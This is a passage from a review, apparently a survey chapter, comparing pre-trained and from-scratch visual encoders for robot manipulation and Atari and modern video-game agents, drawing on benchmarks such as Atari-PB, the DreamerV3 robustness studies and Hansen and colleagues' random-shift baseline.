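Confidence in the frozen encoder had already weakened by then. In *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control*, Hansen, Yuan and colleagues (2023) found that a small network trained from scratch was surprisingly competitive with R3M and MVP. Two years later, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025) described the failure to generalise after even minor changes to the scene as a known weakness of pre-trained features. They added that such features are poor at separating different moments of a task. To address these problems, they supplemented the features with information about how far the task has progressed and trained a module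 to pick out the relevant parts of the image.

The larger change is that researchers now share vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's actions, so they serve as both encoder and policy. *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2025) defines a foundation model for robots by its varied pre-training, its broad range of abilities and how easily others can adapt it. This definition allows for reusable policies as well as reusable features, and it assumes adaptation, whereas the encoders in the 2022 papers were meant to work without it.

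The encoder inside such a model usually comes from a vision-language model, so it has learned from images paired with text, as CLIP and SigLIP did. Developers then usually fine-tune it on robot data. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, combines a SigLIP encoder with DINOv2, a successor to DINO, and its developers fine-tuned both on about 970,000 robot demonstrations. This fits Majumdar and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning ruined policies trained on a few dozen demonstrations and improved those trained on many. But SmolVLA, a small model that Hugging Face released in 2025, still freezes its vision-language part and trains only the part that produces actions.

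Image-text encoders probably fill this role because they come already connected to a language model, which a robot needs to follow instructions. Their results in the early comparisons are unlikely to be the reason, since CLIP trailed MVP and VC-1 on CortexBench and had the lowest average of the five encoders on real robots.

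## The view that task-neutral pre-training transfers furthest: evidence from Atari

The encoders that Majumdar and colleagues compared on CortexBench differed in training data and network design as well as pre-training objective, so we can't tell from their scores which objective transfers best. Atari games allow a cleaner comparison. There are dozens of games, they take little compute to simulate, and public recordings of agents playing them include every action and reward. Researchers can use the same recordings to train one encoder on the images alone, another on the images in order, and others with the actions or rewards added.

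Kim and colleagues compared pre-training objectives on Atari games in 2024 and concluded that task-neutral objectives, which use only images or video, help with the widest range of new games. They argue that an encoder trained to predict actions or rewards keeps whatever mattered in its training games. In Space Invaders, that includes the position of the player's cannon and the direction of the bullets. This information also helps in Assault, another shooting game, but not in Surround, where the player has to avoid trails. Task-neutral training favours more basic information, such as where objects are and how they move, which is useful in almost any game.

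### Earlier tests on Atari

In 2020 Stooke and colleagues found that their pre-trained encoders had limited transfer between Atari games. They pre-trained the encoders on recordings of partly trained agents using Augmented Temporal Contrast (ATC), a temporal contrastive method, then froze them and trained policies on top by reinforcement learning. ATC did well when both stages used the same game. They compared five objectives in four games. Only ATC matched, in Gravitar and Breakout, an agent that learned vision and control together, and it did best of the five in Space Invaders.

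Stooke and colleagues then trained one encoder on eight games at once, and scores fell in three of them. Doubling the number of filters in each layer partly restored the scores, so the encoder had probably been too small. When they trained on seven games and tested on the eighth, scores on most held-out games were lower than with an encoder trained on the game itself, but much higher than with a frozen encoder of random weights. They suggest that different Atari games require conflicting features. In DeepMind Control, which uses simple jointed bodies, an encoder trained on four environments worked well in four new ones.

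They also found that performance on the pre-training task was a poor predictor of performance in the game. Most of their encoders could pick the matching frame out of hundreds more than 90% of the time, regardless of how well the resulting policies played. In Breakout, a poor encoder distinguished frames mainly by the paddle, while a good one relied mostly on the area around the ball.

A year later, Schwarzer, Rajkumar and colleagues (2021), in *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, found that pre-training objectives that use actions did better than ATC. For each of 26 games, they pre-trained an agent on recordings of the game and then let it practise that game for 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play. They scored each agent on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester. The median score was 0.34 without pre-training, 0.20 with their implementation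 of ATC, 0.41 with inverse dynamics and 0.55 with behaviour cloning on the same recordings.

One of their objectives was Self-Predictive Representations (SPR), which predicts the features of later frames from the present features and the actions taken. Alone, it gave a median score of 0.01, far worse than no pre-training, because the features partly collapsed. Adding inverse dynamics prevented the collapse and raised the median to 0.63. Adding a third objective, learning to reach arbitrary goal states, raised it to 0.68. But every agent trained on the same game as its encoder, so the experiment couldn't show which objective would help in a different game.

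### The Atari Pre-training Benchmark

Kim and colleagues designed their benchmark, Atari-PB, to answer that question. They used recordings of DQN, a standard game-playing agent, from ten points in its training, ranging from poor early play to reasonable scores. Two training runs in each of 50 games supplied 200,000 transitions per game, or 10 million in all. A transition consists of an observation, the action taken, the reward and the next observation.

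Every objective used the same encoder architecture, a ResNet-50. Its input is a stack of four consecutive greyscale images, each 84 pixels square, and its output is a 6 by 6 grid with 2,048 features in each cell. Because the images are consecutive, even the objectives that Kim and colleagues class as image-based receive a little information about motion.

After pre-training, they froze the ResNet and trained new layers above it for each game, either by behaviour cloning on 50,000 frames or by reinforcement learning over 50,000 steps. They used three groups of games:

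- the 50 games used in pre-training;
- ten new games of familiar kinds, such as Pong and Seaquest;
- five games with new mechanics: BasicMath, a game of sums; HumanCannonball, in which gravity bends the path of a projectile; Klax, which involves matching colours and stacking; Othello; and Surround.

Each result is an average over three training runs. A score of 0 matches a random agent's play, and 1 matches a reference agent's. The reference agent is DQN in the first two groups. In the third, it is Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, trained for two million steps.

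Two of the objectives, a form of masked autoencoding and CURL, are image-based. CURL uses contrastive learning between two altered copies of the same observation, much as in SimCLR. The other three are video-based: ATC, SiamMAE and a reduced R3M. SiamMAE hides 95% of an observation from one to three steps ahead and trains the network to fill in the gaps using the whole present observation. The reduced R3M keeps only temporal contrast, with the matching observation three steps ahead and a decoy from the same recording six steps ahead. Dropping the language loss isolates temporal contrast, which Nair and colleagues never tested by itself.

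Three more objectives, behaviour cloning, inverse dynamics and SPR, use actions. Kim and colleagues gave SPR a contrastive loss, which discourages the collapse that Schwarzer and colleagues observed. The last three, Decision Transformer and two versions of conservative Q-learning (CQL), also use rewards. Decision Transformer learns to predict the next action from the play so far and a target for the total remaining reward. CQL estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, and penalises high estimates for actions that the recordings don't contain. CQL-M trains these estimates with squared error, while CQL-D predicts a distribution of possible totals.

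The table gives the interquartile means for the 50 training games ("familiar"), the ten new games of familiar kinds ("similar"), and the five new games with new mechanics ("new").

| Objective | Data | Cloning: familiar | Cloning: similar | Cloning: new | RL: familiar | RL: similar | RL: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | none | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
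| MAE | images | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| CURL | images | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| ATC | video | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| SiamMAE | video | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| R3M, temporal part | video | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Behaviour cloning | actions | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| SPR | actions | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
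| Inverse dynamics | actions | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Decision Transformer | rewards | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| CQL-M | rewards | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| CQL-D | rewards | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The scores for new games look high only because they are measured against a weaker reference agent, so we can compare objectives within a group of games but not scores across groups.

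### How well the scores fit the claim

The cloning results show the reversal expected from the argument. CQL-M leads in the familiar games, with 0.33 to ATC's 0.14, but ATC leads in the games with new mechanics, with 0.54 to CQL-M's 0.39.

Two pairs of objectives in the benchmark also differ mainly in whether they relate one moment to another. SiamMAE adds time to masked autoencoding, and ATC adds it to contrastive learning of the kind CURL uses. With behaviour cloning, the temporal version scored higher in both pairs and in all three groups of games, often by a wide margin. This is probably the best evidence in the study, because the encoder and data are the same within each pair and the loss is similar. With reinforcement learning, the temporal version scored higher in four of the six comparisons.

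The broader claim about task-neutral objectives fits the results less well. MAE and CURL are as task-neutral as ATC, yet in the games with new mechanics every objective that uses actions or rewards beat both of them after cloning. In the ten similar games, all three reward-based objectives scored between 0.19 and 0.21 with cloning, while the best video-based one scored 0.16, although Kim and colleagues write that reward-based objectives fell behind video-based ones in both groups of new games.

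The inverse dynamics result is the hardest to reconcile with the claim. This objective has to be trained on actions, so if the argument is right, it should favour whatever the agent controlled in the old games. Yet in the games with new mechanics it scored 0.532, just below ATC's 0.537 and above the other two video-based objectives. The video-based group averaged 0.51 and the action-based group 0.46, but scores within the action-based group differed by almost three times that gap.

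Kim and colleagues also produced heat maps of the parts of the screen that the encoders respond to. The encoders trained on images alone often missed the important objects. Those trained with behaviour cloning or CQL-D focused on the player's own character in Space Invaders and in Assault, which was not in their pre-training data. The maps are consistent with the argument, but they come from a handful of randomly chosen observations.

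### Three games decide the ranking

Five games are very few for an interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest scores. The next table shows the cloning results for each game with new mechanics, converted to the same scale as before.

| Objective | BasicMath | HumanCannonball | Surround | Othello | Klax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.14 | −0.08 | −0.01 | 1.10 | 0.00 |
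| MAE | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 1.10 | 0.00 |
| CURL | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.00 |
| ATC | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 1.10 | 0.01 |
| SiamMAE | 0.98 | −0.01 | 0.50 | 1.11 | 0.01 |
| R3M, temporal part | 0.95 | −0.01 | 0.46 | 1.11 | 0.03 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.02 |
| Inverse dynamics | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 1.11 | 0.01 |
| CQL-D | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 1.11 | 0.01 |

In Othello every encoder beats the reference agent, including the one with random weights, so the game can't distinguish good pre-training from none. In Klax the reference agent scores 2,125 points and the best of the others 67. The interquartile mean mostly discards these two games, and the remaining three largely decide the ranking. For ATC the calculation is

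$$\frac{0.79 + 0.39 + 0.43}{3} \approx 0.54$$

which is the published score.

Inverse dynamics beats ATC in BasicMath and Surround. ATC comes first overall because of HumanCannonball, where it scored 2.8 points, while most of the others scored between 1.0 and 1.5, about the same as a random agent. If ATC had done no better than SiamMAE in that game, its overall score would have dropped to about 0.41, below behaviour cloning. The scale in Surround is also narrow, from −9.98 for the random agent to −7.81 for the reference agent, so the gap of 0.13 in normalised score between inverse dynamics and ATC is less than a third of a point in the game.

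ATC's result on HumanCannonball may not have been a fluke, since it scored about as well on that game in two of the five other versions that Kim and colleagues trained, one with less data and one with a smaller network. In the other three it scored between 1.4 and 1.7. ATC might well come first on a benchmark with 20 games of new kinds, but three games are too few to establish that.

The ranking changes again with reinforcement learning. In the games with new mechanics, inverse dynamics scores highest at 0.16, followed by Decision Transformer and CURL at 0.14, while ATC drops to 0.08. The image, video, action and reward groups average 0.09, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.09. All of these agents play badly, and ATC's did slightly worse than a random agent at BasicMath. Fifty thousand training steps are probably too few for differences between encoders to show up.

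Kim and colleagues point out that the cloning and reinforcement-learning scores correlate, which suggests that a good encoder is good for both. The correlation is 0.85 in the familiar games but 0.63 in those with new mechanics, where one set of scores accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the other.

Kim and colleagues also tested milder novelty by switching 21 of the training games to alternative modes, which alter details such as the colour or shape of objects. The reward-based objectives did best, as they had in the original games. They compare this test to putting a cleaning robot back in the house where it was trained, but with differently coloured furniture. The ranking of objectives therefore depends on how much the test differs from training, and many earlier studies tested only small changes.

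### Masking and small objects

MAE scored lowest of the pre-trained encoders in the cloning tests, in all three groups of games. This seems surprising given its success in robotics, where MVP and VC-1 both used masked autoencoding. Part of the explanation is object size, which in Atari games ranges from several hundred pixels to one or two.

Kim and colleagues sorted 60 games by object size (20 small, 30 medium and 10 large), then compared MAE with CURL, and SiamMAE with ATC. The masking methods tended to do worse when objects were small and better when they were large. In Pong, where the ball is tiny, ATC lost by an average of 6.9 points after cloning and SiamMAE by 16.3. In Kung-Fu Master, which has large fighters, SiamMAE scored 9,548 and ATC 3,971. Exceptions include Boxing, which also has large figures, but where CURL scored 54.7 and MAE 14.9.

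Kim and colleagues suggest that a mask can cover a small object completely. If the mask covers the ball in Pong, the rest of the screen gives few clues to where it is, so the safest guess is an empty background. If the ball is visible, knowing its position does little to help the network fill in the other gaps. In both cases, representing the ball barely improves the reconstruction.

Masking can't be the whole explanation, because SiamMAE leaves the present observation whole and still did badly in Pong. The reconstruction loss probably also contributes, since it weights information by area and a two-pixel ball takes up only about 0.03% of the image. Contrastive learning doesn't weight information this way. If the ball is what distinguishes one moment from another, an encoder has to represent it to find the match.

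Atari-PB also uses a different form of masking from the robotics work. In robotics, the encoder is a transformer that never processes the hidden patches. Kim and colleagues needed a method that worked with a ResNet, so they passed the complete observation through the network and then masked 90% of the cells in its 6 by 6 output. This left three or four visible cells, each corresponding to a square of 14 by 14 pixels.

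Each cell of a ResNet's output draws on a wide area of the image, so the visible cells may already contain information about the masked area. The ResNet is therefore trained on a different task from the transformer, and on much coarser images. MAE's poor result in Atari-PB is good evidence about this version of masking in games with small objects, but weak evidence about MVP or VC-1.

Later work supports the point about size, although mostly outside this benchmark. *Masked strategies for images with small objects* (2025) applied masked autoencoding to microscope images of blood, and both smaller patches and a lower share of hidden patches improved the reconstructions. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) instead changes the reconstruction loss, giving extra weight to the pixels that a segmentation model marks as the ball. This requires knowing in advance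 that the ball is important, which is reasonable for Pong but awkward for an encoder meant for unknown games.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Temporal Correlations*, look for a remedy that doesn't need this knowledge. They argue that speed easily separates objects that are hard to separate by size. Their method picks a random time span and treats frames within it as matches, and frames further away or from other videos as non-matches. Short spans favour fast-moving objects and long spans favour slow ones, so a small ball gets its own share of the training signal. A separate contrastive loss handles the static background. They report faster learning and better final scores on simulated robot and driving tasks, but did not test the method on Atari.

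Masked autoencoding may also be fixable. *Masked Swingers* (2026) combines it with differently altered views of the same photograph and reports 64% less error than MAE when predicting the state of three simple games from the encoder's features. *MotionJEPA* (2026) built the games for this purpose. They are a version of Pong, a game of jumping over cactuses, and a golf game. Their starting positions and actions are randomised so that the ball's position doesn't reveal the bat's. Otherwise, an encoder that represented only the ball could appear to represent the bat too. These tests measure what the features contain, not whether a policy can use them to win.

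### Better data, more data and a larger network

Kim and colleagues repeated the cloning experiments for four objectives while varying the recordings and the size of the encoder. These are the results in the games with new mechanics:

| Pre-training | CURL | ATC | Behaviour cloning | CQL-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main set-up (10 million transitions, mixed play, ResNet-50) | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
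| Weak play only | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Strong play only | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 1 million transitions | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 100 million transitions | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Smaller network (ResNet-18) | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

ATC ranks first in every row, which makes its lead over the other three methods more credible than the main result alone does. This comparison did not include inverse dynamics, ATC's closest competitor.

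Recordings of strong play raised CQL-D's score from 0.32 to 0.34 in the familiar games but lowered it from 0.49 to 0.38 in the games with new mechanics. Behaviour cloning lost about as much in those games. Kim and colleagues think this is because an agent that has mastered a game repeats itself and meets fewer unusual situations than one that is still learning, so its recordings are less varied. Schwarzer and colleagues had also found that expert play was unnecessary, even for an agent that stayed in the same game. Their median score was 0.59 after pre-training on the weak early play of DQN agents, against 0.33 after random play.

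More data helped the action-based and reward-based encoders mainly in the familiar games. As the dataset grew from 1 million to 100 million transitions, CQL-D's score in those games rose from 0.18 to 0.39, and behaviour cloning's rose from 0.14 to 0.31. The effects were mixed in the games with new mechanics, where CURL improved steadily, ATC got slightly worse, and CQL-D was level with ATC at 100 million transitions. Training made only 10 passes over the largest dataset instead of 100, so its encoders saw ten times as many different transitions as in the main set-up but took about the same number of training steps. Longer training might have given a different result.

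The larger network helped all four objectives in the ten similar games. Kim and colleagues describe its benefit in the games with new mechanics as unclear, but all four objectives scored lower there with ResNet-50 than with ResNet-18. The differences are only 0.04 to 0.07, and with three training runs and effectively three games, they could be noise. Still, they don't support the idea that a larger encoder generalises further. Schwarzer and colleagues found large benefits from size, but in games the encoder had already seen in pre-training. The standard three-layer network reached a median of 0.42, and their largest ResNet, with twice the data, reached 0.75.

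### Agents pre-trained on many games

Since 2024, much of the work on transfer between games has used actions, and often rewards, to pre-train agents. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) warns that an agent that plays one game well may not transfer to another, because a new game can change the goal and the meaning of each action as well as the appearance. It describes how *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) trained one agent on 41 Atari games and fine-tuned it on five others.

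*Scaling Offline Model-Based RL via Jointly-Optimized World-Action Model Pretraining* (2024) similarly tested JOWA, an agent that learns to predict both how a game will develop and which actions will lead to reward. After fine-tuning on 5,000 expert transitions per game, or about four playthroughs, JOWA reached an interquartile mean of 0.65 on the scale where DQN scores 1, and larger models scored higher. *MHWA* (2026) repeated the test with a newer agent, which was competitive with JOWA in Pong and Yars' Revenge but weaker in Robotank. In Gravitar, the newer agent's three training runs scored 375, 272 and 284.

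These results show that pre-training with actions and rewards can transfer to new games, but they don't contradict the cloning results of Kim and colleagues. The five test games are Gravitar, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Robotank and Yars' Revenge. Atari-PB places Pong in its similar group and the other four in its familiar group, and pre-training with actions and rewards helped in both groups there too. None of the five has new mechanics as Surround and Klax do.

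Photographs are a less promising source for Atari. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder* (2025) found that in Boxing, a randomly initialised encoder adapted better than encoders pre-trained on ImageNet. The paper suggests that ImageNet training teaches a network to name one main object, so the agent tends to overlook its opponent. Task-neutral objectives don't use labels, but most photographs still show one central object, which may prepare an encoder poorly for a screen full of small ones.

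The most serious challenge to the task-neutral view comes from work on a much wider range of games. *NitroGen* (2026) describes an agent trained by behaviour cloning on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games, with the player's actions extracted automatically from the footage. In unseen games, its task success was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of the same kind of model trained from scratch. *Game-TARS* (2025) reports that its pre-trained agent beat first-time human players at two unfamiliar browser games without any training on them. Neither result separates the effect of the training objective from that of the amount of data. But the argument against learning from actions was that the encoder specialises in the tasks it has seen. It has far less opportunity to do so with more than 1,000 games than with Kim and colleagues' 50, which fall mostly into four genres: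 mazes, tracking, and vertical and horizontal shooting.

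## The view that learning vision from scratch does as well

Many of the gains reported for pre-trained encoders, including MVP's lead of up to 81 points on a real arm, are measured against an encoder trained from scratch along with the policy. These gains look larger when that baseline encoder is trained poorly. Sceptics argue that the early studies did train it poorly, and that a small network trained from scratch with a good recipe does about as well as a large, frozen pre-trained one.

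### A stronger baseline

Hansen and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiments behind three frozen encoders: MVP, R3M and the combined MoCo encoder of Parisi and colleagues. The team was not hostile to pre-training, as Aravind Rajeswaran, one of its senior researchers, had also worked on R3M and the Parisi study.

The researchers used 17 tasks: two with the Adroit hand, five from DeepMind Control, the eight simulated arm tasks from the first MVP paper, and two on a real arm. Some policies learned by behaviour cloning and others by reinforcement learning. The researchers kept the earlier studies' settings, so the frozen encoders were tested under the conditions their developers had chosen.

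The baseline was a convolutional network with four to six layers, trained from scratch. The important addition was a simple technique called random shift. Before each training step, the program pads the image at its edges and crops it back to size at a random place. In behaviour cloning, this moves a 256-pixel-wide image by up to 12 pixels, while the action to copy stays the same. The pixels differ slightly each time, which makes it harder for the network to memorise the demonstrations. Random shift was standard in reinforcement learning from images but uncommon in behaviour cloning.

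The table gives the behaviour-cloning results. Adroit and real-arm scores are success rates in per cent, and DeepMind Control scores are total rewards out of 1,000. The last column shows the best of the three frozen encoders on each task.

| Task | From scratch | From scratch, with random shift | Best frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adroit: turn a pen | 22.0 | 74.8 | 81.3 |
| Adroit: move a ball | 16.9 | 51.4 | 47.5 |
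| Control: Finger Spin | 647.6 | 661.4 | 698.5 |
| Control: Reacher Easy | 261.3 | 657.4 | 615.0 |
| Control: Cheetah Run | 469.8 | 448.9 | 557.6 |
| Control: Walker Stand | 699.0 | 875.5 | 818.2 |
| Control: Walker Walk | 699.4 | 791.6 | 788.0 |
| Real arm: reach | 80.0 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| Real arm: pick up | 25.0 | 55.0 | 35.0 |

With random shift, the small network beat the best frozen encoder on five of the nine tasks. Most of the gaps are small compared with the uncertainty, and the real-arm figures come from only 20 trials per task and two training runs. But the comparison favours pre-training, because it uses the best of three encoders for each task, and nobody would know in advance which one that was. Without random shift, the small network did far worse on Adroit, which suggests that much of the earlier lead of pre-trained encoders there came from comparing them with a badly trained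 network.

Even without random shift, the small network performed about as well as the frozen encoders on most of the eight simulated arm tasks, where policies were trained by reinforcement learning.

Pre-training might still help when demonstrations are scarce. In DeepMind Control, the frozen pre-trained encoders did slightly better than the small network trained from scratch with 10 demonstrations per task, but worse with 100. All the policies did much worse with fewer demonstrations, which Hansen and colleagues take as a sign that learning the policy is the harder problem.

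Frozen encoders did have one clear advantage in training time, because the researchers could compute the features of all the demonstrations once and store them. A training step on Adroit took 0.003 seconds, compared with 0.263 for the small network. But the large encoder has to process each new image when the policy runs, so an episode in DeepMind Control took 11 seconds with the fastest frozen encoder and 3.8 with the small network.

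Hansen and colleagues offer two explanations for the close results. The benchmarks are visually simple, so the task's own images may be enough to learn from. The pre-training images also look very different from the simulated ones. They expected pre-training to matter more once benchmarks had varied and realistic scenes.

### Frozen features or pre-training itself?

These results are stronger evidence against freezing than against pre-training. When Hansen and colleagues fine-tuned R3M on the Adroit demonstrations with random shift, its success rate rose from 64.0% to 80.5%, well above the small network's 63.1%. Without random shift, it fell to 55.5%. The combined MoCo encoder showed the same pattern, while MVP got worse with or without random shift.

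A more recent robot policy shows an even larger difference. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, varied only the encoder and tested each version on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for one robot arm. With a frozen DINOv2 encoder, the policy succeeded 77.2% of the time, about the same as the 78.1% for an identical network trained from scratch. Fine-tuning DINOv2 raised the success rate to 97.0%.

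Starting from a pre-trained encoder didn't always help, even with fine-tuning. A ResNet pre-trained on ImageNet labels reached 74.5%, while the same ResNet trained from scratch reached 82.1%. The team reports using a single random seed for training, so the smaller gaps could be noise, but the gap of nearly 20 points between the frozen and fine-tuned DINOv2 probably isn't.

### Modern video games

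Games are a good test of the limits of pre-training because many look nothing like photographs. Schäfer, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Encoders for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning in Modern Video Games*, compared 10 frozen pre-trained encoders with 12 trained from scratch. The 12 came from six network designs, each trained with and without random changes to the colour, angle and position of the images. All the policies learned by behaviour cloning from human play, with three training runs each.

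In Minecraft, the agent trained on 40 minutes of play, then had one minute to chop a tree in a newly generated world. In Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, a shooting game, it trained on 45 minutes of play, then stood in the middle of an arena and shot approaching enemies. In Minecraft Dungeons, it trained on eight hours of play, then had to fight its way through a long level.

The table shows a selection of results for the first two games.

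| Encoder | Minecraft: successful attempts (%) | Counter-Strike: kills per minute |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet from scratch | 12.7 | 0.4 |
| The same, with altered images | 10.0 | 17.4 |
| Vision transformer from scratch | 24.3 | 0.2 |
| The same, with altered images | 13.7 | 5.4 |
| CLIP, frozen | 11.3 | 6.0 |
| DINOv2 (largest tested), frozen | 32.0 | 5.5 |

DINOv2 did best in Minecraft, and a smaller version of it did best in Minecraft Dungeons. In Counter-Strike, the ResNet trained from scratch did best, with 17.4 kills per minute. A person who doesn't normally play games got 14.3, and no pre-trained encoder got much above 6.

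Counter-Strike looks more like a photograph than the other two games do, so a difference in visual style doesn't explain this. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that the problem may be the grey arena, where enemies hardly stand out from the background. Training on altered images may be a better explanation, since it raised the ResNet from 0.4 kills per minute to 17.4. The frozen encoders couldn't benefit from this because the team had computed their features in advance from the original images. Five of the six networks trained from scratch on unaltered images scored below 3 in Counter-Strike, worse than the better pre-trained encoders.

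Alterations are not a universal remedy, though. In Minecraft they lowered the score of the vision transformer in the table from 24.3% to 13.7%.

Pre-trained encoders coped no better with less data than encoders trained from scratch, contrary to what Schäfer and colleagues expected. With only 14 Minecraft demonstrations (about three and a half minutes of play), the success rate of the largest DINOv2 model fell from 32.0% to 15.0%. A small vision transformer trained from scratch fell from 23.3% to 16.5%, so DINOv2 lost its lead. Like the robot results, this suggests that a better encoder is of limited use when the policy has too few examples to learn from.

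A result on retro games also supports this view. *IPR-1* (2025) compared three encoders of the same design on predicting how such games develop, though not on playing them. The encoder trained from scratch on game images gave the most accurate predictions. V-JEPA 2, which was pre-trained on internet video, came second when fine-tuned and last when frozen.

### Agents that learn a model of their world

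The policies discussed so far either copied demonstrations or learned directly from rewards. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent also learns to predict the results of its actions. DreamerV3, a widely used agent of this kind, trains its policy on sequences of events it has predicted. TD-MPC2, another such agent, uses its predictions to compare possible actions before choosing one. Both predict the next state and the reward from features of the camera image, so good features should be especially valuable to them.

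Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this view with eight public encoders, including CLIP, R3M, DINOv2 and VC-1. They froze each encoder and trained one linear layer to pass its features to the agent. Five of the ten tasks came from DeepMind Control, four were table-top tasks with a robot arm, and one required an agent to collect objects in a simulated 3D world.

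They also tested a visual shift by holding back 20% of the variations in each task for testing. During training, the program varied features such as the background colour, the size of the agent's body or the objects on the table. DreamerV3 had six training runs per encoder on most tasks and TD-MPC2 had four, with 200 test episodes per run.

Agents that learned their encoders from scratch usually needed no more practice than agents with pre-trained encoders, and they needed less in DeepMind Control. They also had the best average scores on the held-out variations. VC-1 was the only pre-trained encoder that did well on both the DeepMind Control and the table-top tasks.

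The researchers also pre-trained encoders to compress and reconstruct images from the tasks themselves. These encoders still did worse than learning from scratch, so the difference between photographs and simulators can't be the whole explanation.

### Why fixed features might make rewards hard to predict

Schneider and colleagues looked for the explanation in the agents' predictions. They trained agents to swing a pendulum upright, then measured their prediction errors over 200 recorded sequences. Errors in predicting the next state correlated only weakly with how well agents using the same encoder performed on the main tasks (−0.22, which could easily be chance). Errors in predicting the reward correlated more strongly with performance (−0.66).

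An encoder that learns along with the agent receives corrections whenever the agent mispredicts a reward, so it can learn to give similar features to situations with similar rewards. The researchers found that it did. A frozen encoder gets no such corrections. If it gives two positions of the pendulum nearly identical features, the agent has to learn from the tiny differences between them that only one earns a reward.

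This account is plausible but incomplete. A correlation of −0.66 accounts for about 44% of the variation in performance, and one encoder allowed accurate reward predictions but still performed badly. The DreamerV3 comparison changed part of the agent's training as well as its encoder. DreamerV3 normally learns partly by reconstructing the camera image, but with a frozen encoder it reconstructed that encoder's features instead.

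Newer work supports the idea that general encoders lack information about reward. *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (Hung, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared encoders on 18 simulated robot tasks, using an algorithm that learns from both stored experience and new attempts. DINOv2, temporal contrast and behaviour cloning did little or no better than random starting weights, even though the encoders could keep learning during the task. The researchers then pre-trained an encoder to help estimate future reward and to tell good actions from poor ones. Its average success rate was 91.7%, compared with 81.0% for random weights.

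That encoder learned from demonstrations of the same task, so it doesn't offer the benefits of a general one. The result also depends partly on the learning algorithm. With PPO, which uses only fresh experience, DINOv2 averaged 90.6% over three of the tasks, against 86.4% for random weights. But DINOv2 did slightly worse on two of those tasks, and the whole gain came from the third, where results with random weights varied widely between the three training runs.

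### Fog, darkness and a different table

Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025) replied in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the earlier tests of DreamerV3 had been too mild. An agent trained with many background colours has practised ignoring colour, but a robot outside the laboratory will also meet changes that nobody thought to include in its training.

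The experiments used DreamerV3 in two simulated environments. In the first, a robot arm with a wrist camera picked up household objects and carried them to a goal. In the second, CARLA, a car drove along a busy four-lane highway. The experiments compared DreamerV3's usual convolutional encoder, trained from scratch, with small versions of DINOv2 and CLIP. Each pre-trained encoder was tested frozen, with its last quarter of layers fine-tuned, and with all its layers fine-tuned. Every version was trained three times.

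For the arm, the easier test used unseen objects and placed them just outside the training area, in a ring one or two centimetres wide. The harder test also changed the table to a darker wood, although the table had always looked the same in training. The car trained in bright, mostly clear weather. Its easier test had fog, cloud and some rain, and its harder test added darkness.

On the easier table-top test, the encoder trained from scratch did best, as Schneider and colleagues would have predicted, and average scores across all the encoders fell by only 4.7%. The darker table changed the ranking completely. On Jones and colleagues' scale, where 0 is a random agent and 1 is the highest possible score, the score of the agent trained from scratch fell by 106%, so it did worse than a random agent. It tended to turn its camera away from the table. With a partly fine-tuned DINOv2 encoder, the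 score fell by 28%.

Results on the highway were similar. The agent trained from scratch lost 79% of its score under the weaker shift and 87% under the stronger one, while frozen DINOv2 lost 6% and 33%.

Full fine-tuning removed much of this protection, and agents trained this way failed on the darker table and in the worst weather. Partial fine-tuning had the best average score under the hardest shift in three of four comparisons. The exception was DINOv2 on the highway, where the frozen version did better.

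Jones and colleagues tested what the encoders lost in fine-tuning by using their features to classify ImageNet photographs. Accuracy dropped sharply after full fine-tuning, so the encoders had lost much of what they learned in pre-training. Partial fine-tuning preserved more of it and still let the encoder adapt to the task.

The results supported the sceptics' view of learning speed, as no encoder learned significantly faster than the one trained from scratch in either environment. Fine-tuning the pre-trained encoders didn't help either, which weakens the idea that they fail to speed up learning because their features are fixed. The results suggest instead that a small convolutional network learns useful features very quickly.

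### Changes of a familiar kind and changes of a new kind

The two DreamerV3 studies tested different kinds of generalisation, so their seemingly contradictory results may be compatible. Schneider and colleagues varied factors such as background colour during training and held back some of the values for testing, while Jones and colleagues tested changes to factors that had stayed constant during training.

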